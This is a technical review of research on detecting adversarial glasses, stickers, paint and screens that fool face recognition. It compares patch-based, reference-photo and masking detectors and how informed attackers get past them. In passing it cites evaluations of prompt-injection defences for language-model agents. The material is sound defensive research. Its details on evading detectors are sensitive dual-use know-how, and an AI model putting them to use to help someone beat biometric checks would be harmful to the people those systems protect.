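| Mouth region | 23.4% | 40.4% | 35.5% |
| 51 small squares around facial landmarks | 15.3% | 25.6% | 17.7% |
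| Whole face, then regions the network marked | 10.1% | 13.5% | 21.6% |

On average, the second stage worked well. The error rate for half masks fell from 12.8% to 2.8%, and the rate for silicone masks from 23.1% to 6.3%. Paper glasses did not benefit. Their rate rose by 1.1 points, or between one and two videos, so there was probably no real change. (Another of Deb and Jain's tables gives 23.6% for paper glasses with the finished network, but the average in the same row is only correct with 13.5%.)

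The small squares, at 32 by 32 pixels each, are the closest match to patches. Training on them doubled the error rate for paper glasses but reduced it by more than a quarter for funny-eye glasses. Even training on the eye region, which holds little besides the glasses, was no better than training on the whole face for either kind. So giving accessories a larger share of the training picture does not reliably help a detector recognise new ones.

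Mouth-only training did worse than whole-face training, probably because many of the fakes leave the mouth uncovered, so the network was learning from pictures labelled as attacks that showed an ordinary mouth. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling each patch by the number of attacked pixels it contains.

The size of the gap between known and new accessories stands out more than any difference between the methods. Deb and Jain also trained their finished network on all 13 kinds, and set the threshold to reject 2% of real faces in both cases:

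| Accessory | Caught when in the training set | Caught when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Paper glasses | 95.7% | 42.9% |
| Funny-eye glasses | 95.6% | 33.0% |

The two columns come from different splits of the videos, but a drop of more than half is too large for the difference in splits to be the main cause. The test was also fairly mild, because both accessories were odd glasses. Even so, the network trained on funny-eye glasses missed most of the paper glasses, and the one trained on paper glasses missed most of the funny-eye glasses.

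### Later results with real objects

Newer methods have not solved the problem. In *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing*, Ji and colleagues (2025) taught a network, already trained to match pictures with text, descriptions of real and fake faces using only photos of real faces. They trained it on one dataset and tested it on a later version of SiW-M. The average of its error rates on real and fake faces was 18.9% over 14 kinds of attack, better than the four earlier methods in the comparison. That average was 30.9% for paper glasses and 40.5% for funny-eye glasses, where guessing would give 50%.

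These figures aren't comparable with Deb and Jain's, because the network was trained without examples of any attack and was tested on images from new cameras. But partial coverings were again among the hardest attacks to detect. Impersonation makeup, which affects the whole face, had an error rate of only 2.4%.

*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* describes the best existing method's equal error rate on T-shirt attacks, about 12.5%, as comparable to the best current results for unknown attacks. Xie and colleagues' rates of zero seem to come from an easier test. Their "unfamiliar" attacks still put a computed pattern on the eyes or forehead, and the detector had trained on patterns in those places or on random shapes filled by the same method.

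A patch detector wouldn't necessarily miss half of all new adversarial accessories. Paper glasses are plain, while adversarial patterns are often busy and colourful, which may make them easier to detect. Neither study shows whether they are, because one used adversarial patterns without real objects and the other used real objects without those patterns.

### From pasted patterns to worn accessories

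Xie and colleagues did not print or photograph any accessories, which is the biggest gap in their evidence. A worn accessory bends, reflects light and casts shadows, and the printer and camera both change its colours. All of this can weaken an attack. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) reports that the strength of attacks using worn stickers varied with the lighting and the wearer's expression.

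An attack can lose most of its effect when it moves from edited photos to real faces, as tests of face paint show. *Adversarial Camouflage* describes patterns of stripes and chevrons computed to prevent recognition. When an image generator added the best pattern to photos, the average accuracy of ten recognisers fell to 26%. The researchers then painted it on 20 people, and accuracy was 80%, compared with 99.5% for bare faces. The real photos were well lit and each person's were all taken on the same day, which makes recognition easier and explains part of the gap between 26% and 80%.

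Printing an accessory could make it harder or easier to detect. Printing blurs fine detail, so a detector that relies on sharp, pixel-sized texture may miss the pattern. But real paper has edges, glare and shadows that a digitally pasted pattern lacks, and a detector trained on photographs could use them. If printing also weakens the pattern, failing to detect it is less dangerous.

Pasting can also leave clues unrelated to the attack. A pasted pattern has clean borders and none of the camera noise or compression in the surrounding photo. A network could learn to detect that mismatch and score close to 100% without learning anything useful about accessories. The patch detectors would have an advantage here because they enlarge each piece threefold, so the network receives the borders at higher magnification. If that explains any of their lead over the whole-image detector, the lead would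 shrink with printed accessories.

A small experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could photograph twenty people wearing printed glasses and stickers, then run both kinds of detector on the same photos. Peng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of Adversarial Facial Accessory Presentation Attacks Using Local Face Differential*, built a database of accessories recorded with different cameras and lighting, but for a method that also needs a reference photo of the person.

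Large public comparisons are less helpful. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition for detectors that included several attacks entrants had not trained on, but all of these were changes to image files, such as faint noise or a grid of black lines. The paper also notes that NIST's evaluation does not explicitly address adversarial attacks, which makes printed glasses less likely to be among its six undisclosed kinds of attack.

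Existing liveness checks may not catch the adversarial accessories that detectors miss. In *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022), five volunteers wore 3D-printed adversarial glasses. The paper reports that such attacks pass a commercial liveness check more consistently because they hardly change the depth of the face.

### Ordinary glasses, hats and masks

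A detector should also accept people who wear harmless accessories. The proper control is to put ordinary glasses, patterned frames, hats and face masks on the same people and count how often the detector rejects them. Xie and colleagues did not run this control.

Xie and colleagues' CelebA test works as a partial control for glasses, although they don't present it as one. The detector trained on VGGFace rejected only three of 10,177 ordinary faces. If one person in 20 wore glasses, the detector would have accepted at least 506 of about 509 wearers. CelebA includes labels for eyeglasses and hats, so Xie and colleagues could have reported the exact numbers.

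Ordinary glasses therefore seem to cause few false alarms, at least for that detector. A collection of portraits would not reveal a problem with thick, brightly printed frames, because too few people wear them. These two collections would not reveal a problem with surgical masks either, since both date from before the pandemic made masks common.

Coverings may lead a detector to reject real faces. Some of the real faces that Deb and Jain's detector rejected were brightly lit or partly covered. They think training on regions may cause these errors, since it teaches the network to react to small areas. Patch detectors train entirely on small areas and reject a face because of a single one, so they may be at least as prone to this mistake. Deb and Jain show examples but don't count them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

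Attack researchers use controls more often, but they use them to find out what fools a recogniser. In the face-paint study, a random pattern lowered recognition accuracy only to 95%, so paint alone does little. Such pictures would be just as informative for testing a detector. A detector that rejects the random pattern as often as the computed one is detecting paint, and would also reject football fans with painted faces.

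### Accessories from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks use accessories other than colourful glasses and hat stickers, and each type differs from Xie and colleagues' training data in its own way. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a grey printed sticker for the forehead using only the similarity scores that the recogniser returned. Ten people wore the sticker on video, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames, and FaceNet, which was not used to design the sticker, did so in 92% to 99%.

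A detector trained on hat stickers has been trained on forehead patches, but not on smooth grey blobs like those in Kaznacheev and colleagues' patch. The whole-image detector missed 16% of hats when only the recogniser changed. This patch also comes from a different method and has no colour, so the detector would probably miss it more often. The patch detectors coped with the change of recogniser, so they may do better here too. These are guesses, because Kaznacheev and colleagues tested no detector. In image files, a plain grey rectangle fooled ArcFace only 2.3% of the time, against 80.7% for their patch, so the rectangle would make a good control for testing a detector.

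Face paint differs from Xie and colleagues' two accessories in both pattern and position. Broad stripes look nothing like a small, busy sticker, and neither accessory covers the cheeks as paint does. A patch detector would have several painted patches to examine and would need to flag only one. But if it has learned that patches without eyes or forehead are always harmless, having more painted patches would help little.

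The same weakness could matter for a pattern near the mouth. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed adversarial patterns on a phone that five volunteers held near the lower face. Their best version stopped a commercial camera from identifying the person in 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier attacks shown on the same screen. A black, white or random screen did not have this effect. Leonenkova and colleagues did not test the manufacturer's defences.

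A rule that rejects anyone holding an object in front of their face may be more useful against this attack than a pattern detector. A guard would also notice the phone. At an unattended door, a detector trained only on glasses and hats would have to recognise a glowing screen in a position where none of its training attacks appeared.

*Face De-Identification* explains that anti-spoofing systems can detect flat accessories and commercial recognisers often resist them. Some newer attacks therefore use 3D-printed shapes fitted to the face instead. *Adversarial Camouflage* reports that one of these can get past both recognisers and anti-spoofing defences, although it needs specialised printing and a close fit.

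Low-contrast patches are the one newer type with measured results against several defences. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, computed patches that blend into the picture beneath them. When they showed 28 people pairs of original and attacked pictures, the participants picked out the attacked one only 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for another attack that also limits how much each pixel changes. They then tested six defences on photos of objects, aiming to make a classifier call each one a toaster. These are the shares of attacks that still succeeded:

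| Defence | Conspicuous patch | Low-contrast patch |
|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| SAC | 2.7% | 100% |
| DW | 1.4% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 98.6% |

Most of these defences find and repair the suspicious area instead of rejecting the image, and several assume that an adversarial patch stands out. SAC is the most relevant to Xie and colleagues' detectors because it uses a network trained to mark a patch's pixels. It stopped nearly all the conspicuous patches but none of the low-contrast ones. A detector trained on bright glasses could also miss low-contrast accessories.

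The table overstates the threat to a camera. Dutta and Zhang fitted each patch to one particular photo, starting from the pixels already there. To fool a camera, a person would have to wear a print that matches their own skin in the current lighting. Printed versions worked in 70% of tests on objects, so the attack survives printing to some extent, but Dutta and Zhang tested it on faces only in image files.

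## Attackers who know the detector

The attacks described so far aimed only at the face recogniser. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, calls resistance to attackers who don't know about the defence an "absolute bare-minimum". Xie and colleagues built attacks that also try to get past the detector. When the attacker lacked the detector's weights, whole-image detectors still missed many of these attacks, while patch detectors caught nearly all of them. When the attacker had the weights, patch detectors missed more than a third.

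### What the test attack aims for

The attacker searches for a pattern that misleads the recogniser, gets a low attack score from the detector and varies smoothly from pixel to pixel. The parameter α sets the weight of the detector's score in this search.

The attack was almost as strong when it also had to pass a detector. Hat stickers for impersonation had an average similarity to the target of 0.457 when aimed at the recogniser alone, and 0.446 to 0.448 when they also had to pass one of the three detectors. For dodging and for glasses, the averages changed by at most 0.015.

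This suggests that the detectors mostly rely on features that an accessory can do without. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences for networks that find people in pictures and found two, Zmask and Jedi, that avoid this problem. Both look for properties that make a patch effective, such as unusually strong responses inside the network, so an attacker who removes those properties also weakens the attack. Jedi still missed most of the low-contrast patches described earlier. Xie and colleagues' similarity figures give no sign that getting past their detectors weakens an attack to a similar degree.

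### Without the weights

For the strategy-leaked test, Xie and colleagues computed attacks against the ResNet-18 version of each design. They then ran them on detectors of the same design built on other networks. These are the shares of attacks that got through:

| Network | Accessory | Whole image | Even patches | Random patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3-small | Hats | 8.65% | 0% | 0% |
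| MobileNet-v3-small | Glasses | 5.89% | 0% | 0.57% |
| Inception-v3 | Hats | 16.06% | 0% | 0% |
| Inception-v3 | Glasses | 3.30% | 0.10% | 0% |
| VGG-11 | Hats | 46.58% | 0% | 3.80% |
| VGG-11 | Glasses | 18.54% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

When attackers knew the detector, the whole-image MobileNet detector missed about 150 attacks, though it had caught all 2,104 by unaware attackers. Across all three networks, the whole-image detectors missed about one attack in six, the even-patch detectors missed two out of 6,312, and the random-patch detectors missed 47.

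Of the 1,052 hats computed against the ResNet-18 version of the even-patch detector, 1,002 got past it, but none got past the MobileNet, Inception or VGG version. Their success depended on the weights of that one network. With the whole-image design, between 9% and 47% of the hats also worked on another network.

Xie and colleagues explain the random-patch design's slightly worse result by saying that the attacks computed against it are stronger. These attacks could be stronger against detectors in general, since a pattern that goes undetected when the image is cut in many different ways can't depend on the details of one grid. They can't be stronger against the recogniser, because the similarities are practically the same. Running them on the even-patch detectors would have tested the explanation. Of the 47 misses, 40 were hats that got past the VGG-11 detector. On the other two networks,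 the random-patch detectors missed six attacks and the even-patch detectors missed one, which is too few to rank the designs.

Wang and colleagues note that attackers in practice rarely have full access to a model and often prepare their attacks on a substitute, so this test reasonably represents a real threat. It favours the attacker in one respect, because Xie and colleagues trained the substitute on the same pictures as the real detectors. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) require an attacker with this level of knowledge to train the substitute on separate pictures.

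In other respects the test is too easy on the detector. The attacker always guesses the wrong network, although *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a convincing test should at least give the attacker the network's architecture, its training method and the ability to query it. An obvious addition would be to attack one ResNet-18 detector with patterns computed against another trained from different random starting weights.

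The attacker also gets no feedback from the real detector. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents that browse the web, allows an attacker who knows the defence but not its weights up to ten rounds of queries. It treats reusing an attack made for another system, with no queries, as a separate setting, and Xie and colleagues' strategy-leaked test matches that one. An attacker who owns the same model of phone as the victim would have more information than the attacker in Xie and colleagues' test.

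### With the weights

In the model-leaked test, each ResNet-18 detector faced the attacks computed against it:

| Design | Hats missed | Glasses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 100% | 99.14% |
| Even patches | 95.25% | 68.63% |
| Random patches | 59.13% | 36.50% |

The whole-image detector had caught every familiar attack, but it caught only nine of these 2,104. This was predictable, because Carlini and Wagner had already defeated all ten of the detectors they examined, which were meant to catch faint digital perturbations. One of the ten was, like Basic, a separate network trained to tell ordinary pictures from attacked ones. It was 98% accurate on handwritten digits against attackers who didn't know about it, but attackers who had its weights got past it every time with perturbations only slightly larger than before.

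Random cutting helps against an attacker who has the detector's weights. If the detector uses even patches, such an attacker can adjust the pattern until all nine pieces pass. Random cuts make this harder because the attacker can't tell from the weights where the next cuts will fall. They made no useful difference in the strategy-leaked test because the patch detectors were already catching nearly everything.

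Random cuts are also a better kind of secret than weights. Carlini and colleagues tell testers to assume the attacker knows how a defence works, but allow the defender a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by using the system. A detector that chooses new random cuts for every picture replaces its secret each time. Weights are much harder to protect when the detector runs on a phone, because every phone contains a copy, and replacing the weights means training a new network and sending out an update. They are safer on a company's own server.

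The random-patch detector missed 622 of 1,052 hats. Glasses were harder than hats to get past every detector design, possibly because thin frames give the attacker fewer pixels to alter than a solid sticker does.

### Is fooling many patches exponentially difficult?

Xie and colleagues' claim that attacking many patches is "exponentially difficult" can now be checked against their own results. Suppose that a hat touches three patches and that the attacker fools each one independently with probability $q$. The even-patch detector missed 95.25% of hats, so

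$$q^3=0.9525\quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx 0.984$$

The attacker would have to fool each patch 98.4% of the time. At that rate, even an accessory that touched all nine patches would get through 86% of the time. The exponent in the formula matters only if each patch has a fair chance of catching the attack, and here the patches had almost none. If the patches tend to fail together, $q$ could be lower, but then using several patches would add little protection.

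The results for glasses support the claim more strongly. The miss rate of 68.63% corresponds to a $q$ of 88.2%, compared with 99.14% for the whole image, so patches did make this attack harder. But an exponential effect is only one possible explanation. Testing it would require several grids, for example with 4, 9 and 16 patches, to see whether the miss rate falls by a constant factor with each extra patch the glasses touch.

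The strategy-leaked results fit the claim much better. The whole-image VGG-11 detector missed 46.58% of hats. If each of three patches were independently as easy to fool, a patch detector would miss about 10% of hats, or 106 out of 1,052. The even-patch version missed none, and the random-patch version missed 40. An attacker without the weights can't check whether every patch passes and needs luck on each one, while an attacker with the weights can work on all the patches together and relies much less on luck.

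"Difficult" might also refer to the computation an attack needs, which Xie and colleagues don't report. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* rejects computation as a measure of security. A defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second if the attack succeeds equally often on both.

The number of possible cuts is also a poor measure of how secure a detector is. Carlini and colleagues warn that a huge number of random choices may not make a defence much harder to beat, because a pattern that works for a moderate number of them often works for the rest. The random-patch design can cut a picture in about 31 million ways, yet 59% of the hats still got past it.

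### Three attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again, and the detector will cut the next picture differently. If each attempt with glasses has an independent 36.5% chance of getting past the random-patch detector, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is

$$1-(1-0.365)^3\approx 0.74$$

| Attempts | Glasses, random patches | Hats, random patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5% | 59.1% |
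| 3 | 74.4% | 93.2% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 99.99% |

The even-patch detector always returns the same result for the same image file, so its miss rates stay at 68.6% for glasses and 95.3% for hats over repeated attempts. By this calculation, the random-patch detector no longer has the lower miss rate by the third attempt with glasses and the fourth with hats.

The attempts may well not be independent, though. The 36.5% is an average over 1,052 attacks, apparently with one inspection each. If every pair of glasses passes 36.5% of all possible cuts, three attempts succeed 74% of the time. If 36.5% of the pairs pass every cut and the others pass none, the figure stays at 36.5%. If half the pairs pass 73% of cuts and the other half never pass, the figure is 49%. Any difference between pairs lowers the figure, so 74% is the maximum for an attacker who picks a pair at random. An attacker with the weights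 can do better by checking beforehand which pair passes most often.

Xie and colleagues could have settled this by inspecting each attack ten times and reporting how often each one passed. Changes in pose and lighting at a real camera would complicate the calculation further. These figures also cover only the detector, and an impersonator still has to fool the recogniser.

A limit on attempts helps only if it is strict. An early draft of the US digital identity guidelines set a 30-second pause after ten consecutive biometric attempts, according to a comment on the draft from BIO iTC, a technical group for biometric security. If attempts are independent, an attacker with the weights would almost certainly succeed within ten.

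The operator could counter repeated attempts by cutting each picture in three different random ways and rejecting it if any patch looks suspicious. If the cuts were independent, only 4.9% of the glasses would pass, and an attacker with three attempts would succeed 14% of the time instead of 74%. The network would have to run 27 times per picture instead of nine, and the false-rejection rate could triple. The ResNet-18 version rejected none of the 526 ordinary faces, so it may be able to tolerate that increase. The benefit would shrink if some pairs of glasses pass nearly every cut.

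### How strong was the test attack?

A detector can do well in such a test because it is robust or because the attack is poor. Xie and colleagues kept α at 0.001 throughout the model-leaked test. In a separate experiment they raised it, and ran the new attacks on MobileNet detectors whose weights the attacker didn't have:

| Attacks missed | α = 0.001 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, hats | 8.65% | 18.54% | 22.53% |
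| Whole image, glasses | 5.89% | 22.15% | 20.34% |
| Random patches, hats | 0% | 0.48% | 3.14% |
| Random patches, glasses | 0.57% | 3.42% | 9.13% |

The number of glasses that Xie and colleagues' random-patch detector missed rose from 6 to 96 as α increased, so their conclusion that it is not sensitive to α is hard to accept. It missed fewer glasses than the whole-image detector at every setting, but its lead shrank. The whole-image detector missed ten times as many at the lowest α and only 2.2 times as many at the highest. The random-patch detector's miss rate was still rising at the highest α, so the worst case is probably higher than 9.13%.

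Some of those extra misses may be harmless, because putting more emphasis on the detector could make an attack worse at fooling the recogniser. Xie and colleagues don't report how well the attacks with a higher α fool it. But at an α of 0.001 the attacks had lost almost no similarity, so the attacker could probably have raised α further without weakening them much. Carlini and colleagues note that settings of this kind can change an attack's success rate by an order of magnitude, and they advise testers to choose the stronger setting when in doubt.

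In the model-leaked test, the whole-image detector missed every adversarial hat, the even-patch detector missed more than 95% of them, and the random-patch detector missed 59%. A stronger attack could only have narrowed the gap between the whole-image and random-patch detectors for hats, because the whole-image detector's miss rate was already at its maximum.

Each design also faced a different set of attacks. This is right for attackers who know the detector, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* also refines its attacks separately for each defence, but the comparison is fair only if the attacks are equally well made. Carlini and colleagues recommend running every attack on every defence and counting an example as lost if any attack succeeds. Xie and colleagues could have done this with little extra work, because they had four sets of attacks on the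 same 526 faces, including attacks made without knowledge of the detector.

Their attack may work less well against patch detectors than against whole-image ones. It optimizes an average over all the patches, but the detector rejects a picture because of a single patch, so a pattern can do well on average and still be caught. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found this kind of mismatch in several published tests, where the quantity the attack optimized was a poor guide to whether it would succeed.

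### Did the attack allow for random cuts?

Xie and colleagues don't say whether they designed their attack to work against many different cuts of the image or only one. If only one, the random-patch detector may have done better largely because the attack didn't account for the defence's main feature.

Carlini and colleagues suggest a check for any random defence. The tester switches the randomness off and confirms that the attack succeeds, then switches it back on and confirms that the success rate falls. If the attack fails even without randomness, the attack itself probably needs fixing. Testing against the even-patch detector is a rough version of this check. The hat attack passes, with a success rate of 95.25%. The result for glasses is less convincing, because almost a third of them failed against a detector that the attacker knew completely. Patches may be that good at catching glasses,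 or the attack may have been too weak, in which case the 36.5% success rate against random patches is too low as well.

The even-patch detector isn't an exact substitute, because its network was trained on only one grid. A better check would run the random-patch detector's own network with fixed cuts. Lucas and colleagues recommend publishing a fixed version of every random defence for this purpose. This check would also show why random patches do better. Xie and colleagues attribute the advantage to the attacker's uncertainty about the cuts, but the network was also trained on patches of many shapes and sizes, which may have made it harder to fool however the image is cut. If fixed cuts were about as robust, as fixed noise was for two of the defences Lucas and colleagues studied, an operator could keep most of the benefit without giving attackers a new random set of cuts on every attempt.

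Results for similar defences suggest caution. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) examined three defences that randomly alter a picture before classifying it, one by cropping and rescaling. Informed attackers defeated all three, although more randomness made the attacks harder.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) found a pattern in chatbot defences much like the one Xie and colleagues found. A strong attack reduced the robustness of most fixed defences to nearly 0%, while some random ones still appeared more than 60% robust. The paper treats the 60% as a loose upper limit, because a better attack might succeed more often, and recommends also proving a lower limit mathematically. Xie and colleagues' 59.13% and 36.50% are likewise best read as the least that an attacker with the weights can achieve.

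### Tests with informed attackers since 2017

Researchers who propose a defence now usually test it themselves against informed attackers. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one by fitting existing techniques more carefully to each defence. Xie and colleagues deserve credit for running informed tests, but such tests have a poor record when a defence's own designers run them.

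*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that informed attackers have bypassed more than 50 published defences. It also says that public rankings of robust models excluded defences that were hard to evaluate, including random ones. That rule would have excluded the random-patch detector but not the even-patch detector.

Zheng and colleagues similarly found that attackers who knew the defence could substantially bypass existing protections against printed patches. SAC, which marks the pixels of a patch, was easy to bypass. PAD held up well, but it takes about 30 seconds per picture, far too long for unlocking a door or a phone. DIFFender, which uses a random process to find and repair patches, resisted better than NutNet, another defence built on a generative network. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty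 of training an attack against a random process. As with random cuts, it is therefore unclear whether DIFFender is more robust or only harder to test.

More recent guidance mostly concerns language models, but it agrees with the older work on images. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats fixed attacks as a useful baseline that can overstate security, and tests its own defences against attackers who know them. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that even resistance to faint changes in images remains largely unsolved after a decade of research, and that many evaluations still lack rigour.

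Certification doesn't yet follow this practice. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that if the attacks used in a test are flawed, a certificate based on it may be invalid. In *Brief comments on 63B-4*, a public comment to NIST, Bringer (2024) argues that tests under ISO/IEC 30107-3 miss the weaknesses of current products, and recommends security evaluations in which the examiner looks for them. This is one commenter's opinion, but Xie and colleagues' whole-image detector illustrates the concern. It would have missed no attacks in a laboratory test limited to familiar hats and glasses, but an examiner with its weights would have got past it almost every time.

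## Designs between one score and nine patches

Basic gives the whole image one score, while Xie and colleagues' patch detectors classify nine patches independently. Designs between these extremes also use local evidence. Some compare each region of the face with an earlier photo or cover the suspicious pixels. Others limit how far an accessory's influence can spread inside the network, or divide the face into tiles and pass information between them.

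### Comparing regions with a reference photo

Peng and colleagues give their detector two pictures, the suspicious one and a reference photo of the person it is supposed to show. The detector extracts features from the same local regions of both faces, computes the differences, and combines them adaptively instead of weighting every region equally. Detectors of makeup attacks also compare two pictures, but they use embeddings of the whole face.

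A simplified version of the calculation shows why the weights matter:

$$D=\sum_r w_r\,d(a_r,b_r)$$

Here $a_r$ and $b_r$ are the features of region $r$ in the two pictures, $d$ is the distance between them, and the weights $w_r$ add up to 1. Take a genuine user who has bought new glasses since the reference photo, and an impersonator in adversarial glasses, with these invented distances:

| Region | Genuine user, new glasses | Impersonator, adversarial glasses |
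|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Nose | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Mouth | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chin | 0.1 | 0.7 |

With equal weights, the genuine user scores 0.30 and the impersonator 0.68, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. If the eyes get a weight of 0.7 and the other regions 0.1 each, the genuine user scores 0.60 and the impersonator 0.57, so the genuine user looks slightly more suspicious than the impersonator.

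Adversarial glasses can shift the embedding of an impersonator's whole face, because the recogniser combines information from every region. But they don't change the mouth, so comparing the impersonator's mouth separately with the target's still shows two different people. This also makes the method hard to defeat for an attacker who knows how it works, at least if the detector keeps the regions separate.

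The method can't distinguish someone dodging recognition from a genuine user with new glasses, because in both cases the uncovered regions match the person's own photo. Surveillance cameras also usually have no reference photo to compare with, since the people they film don't claim an identity. The method therefore suits phones and border gates better than watchlists.

Peng and colleagues tested the detector on accessories recorded by real cameras, evidence that Xie and colleagues lack. They report that it generalised well to patterns, objects, lighting and cameras missing from its training data, and that it outperformed existing detectors of adversarial examples and of presentation attacks. That makes it the most directly relevant design in this section, although an operator would still want to know its false-rejection rate for people who have changed their glasses, grown a beard or aged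 ten years since the reference photo.

The reference must also be trustworthy, because an attacker who can replace it with their own photo doesn't need an accessory. A passport chip holds a signed photo, but many systems store only embeddings. They could store features for each region instead, but replacing the detector would then require recomputing those features, which is a problem that separate detectors were meant to avoid.

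### Marking the accessory and covering it

A system doesn't need a reference if it can find the accessory and ignore it. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) built a defence, *RADAP*, that covers the suspicious pixels so the recogniser can identify the person from the rest of the face. This would help a surveillance operator, who learns little from a rejection.

The defence starts with a segmenter, a network that estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to an attack and marks the pixels that score above 0.5. Liu and colleagues trained it on adversarial patterns in random blob shapes covering 2% to 30% of the face, so that it would not depend on the outline of one accessory. They also gave extra weight to errors along the shapes' edges.

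Their results are recognition accuracies, not detection rates. In the main tests, the recogniser had to pick the wearer's name from a list of 100 people, and the accuracy is the share of pictures it named correctly. If the segmenter finds the glasses in all of 100 attacked pictures, but the recogniser names only 85 of the wearers correctly because it can no longer use their eyes, the detection rate is 100% and the recognition accuracy is 85%. Accuracy can also be higher than the detection rate, since a recogniser may name someone correctly even when the segmenter has missed the attack. Neither figure can be converted into the FAR that Xie and colleagues report.

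Without any defence, dodging attacks with glasses reduced accuracy from 94.09% to zero. With the segmenter, accuracy was 91.39%, almost the same as the 91.42% Liu and colleagues got by covering exactly the adversarial pixels. The remaining loss of about 2.7 points came from covering part of the face.

However, the segmenter is itself a neural network, and attackers who had its weights could make patterns that it could barely detect. Accuracy against adversarial glasses then fell to 16.45%.

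### An 8 by 8 grid

Liu and colleagues responded with a step they call "split and fill", which divides the segmenter's 112 by 112 pixel output into an 8 by 8 grid. Each cell contains 196 pixels (14 by 14). If the segmenter has marked more than 14 pixels in a cell, the system covers the whole cell. Otherwise it leaves the whole cell uncovered.

When a solid sticker fills a cell, an attacker can now keep it uncovered only by making the segmenter leave at least 182 of the cell's 196 pixels unmarked. A few scattered marks are enough to cover the cell, though they would have covered almost nothing before.

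The grid also removes much more of the face. The example glasses from the section on patches cover 6.5% of the picture. Scaled down to 112 by 112 pixels, they put more than 14 pixels into each of 18 cells, so the grid covers 18/64, or 28%, of the picture, including both eyes. This is why the grid lowers accuracy against attackers who don't know about the defence, as the table shows for dodging attacks:

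| Shape of the attack | Unaware, no grid | Unaware, grid | Weights leaked, no grid | Weights leaked, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 91.39% | 84.72% | 16.45% | 82.85% |
| Sticker | 92.55% | 91.28% | 71.90% | 91.15% |
| Respirator mask | 87.46% | 83.55% | 4.61% | 81.81% |
| Random blobs | 78.86% | 69.79% | 26.40% | 69.75% |

Adding the grid is clearly worthwhile if the reported figures are right. It lowers performance by 6.67 points against unaware attackers with glasses but raises it by 66.4 points against informed ones. Accuracy on ordinary faces is almost unchanged, at 94.00% without the grid and 94.01% with it.

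The last column may overstate the defence's robustness, though. With the grid in place, attackers' knowledge of the whole defence lowered accuracy by less than two points for every shape, and by only 0.04 points for random blobs. Thin frames should be the grid's weak spot, because the example glasses cover only about 18 pixels in one of the 18 cells, and hiding four of those pixels would leave the cell uncovered. Liu and colleagues explain that their informed attack used a smooth approximation of the segmenter's cut-off at 0.5. They don't mention one for the grid, which also has a hard cut-off. If the attack didn't account for the grid, the attackers were not fully informed, and a better attack might bring accuracy well below 82.85%.

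The patterns in these tests were also milder than a printed accessory can be. All the attacks were made in image files, and each pixel could change by at most 30% of its range. The attacks still fooled the undefended recogniser despite this limit. A bolder pattern would probably be easier to find, but it would be unlike anything in the segmenter's training set.

### What masking requires of the recogniser

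Covering the accessory works only if the recogniser can recognise faces with parts missing. Liu and colleagues trained RADAP's recogniser on pictures with random blobs removed. Without this training, accuracy was only 64.23% even with a perfect mask over the glasses, compared with 91.42% for the recogniser that had it. To add RADAP to an existing system, an operator would probably have to retrain the recogniser and recompute all the stored embeddings.

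The segmenter transfers well. Liu and colleagues trained it on dodging attacks against one recogniser, MobileFaceNet. With the grid, accuracy against adversarial glasses was still 86% to 90% for attacks on three other recognisers, about 85% for three stronger attack methods and 84.89% for impersonation attacks.

They also tested systems that compare embeddings, as phones and border gates do, by measuring how often two pictures of the same person still matched at a match FAR of one in a thousand. Under attacks with glasses, the share ranged from 73.10% for a small network to 97.73% for a transformer, compared with about 98% to 99.5% on ordinary pictures. The choice of recogniser mattered more than whether the system used the grid.

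Varied shapes in the training data seem to have helped more than extra weight on the edges. On new random blobs, a segmenter trained on rectangles reached 65.87% accuracy, or 77.57% with the extra weight. One trained on blobs reached 78.76% without the extra weight and 78.86% with it. This fits Xie and colleagues' result that a detector trained on random shapes could detect hats and glasses.

### A limit on the accessory's reach

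Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the segmenter makes it difficult to prove anything about their defence. Xiang and colleagues designed PatchGuard so that they could prove, for some images, that no pattern would change the classifier's answer. Their proofs cover classifiers of everyday objects, not face recognisers.

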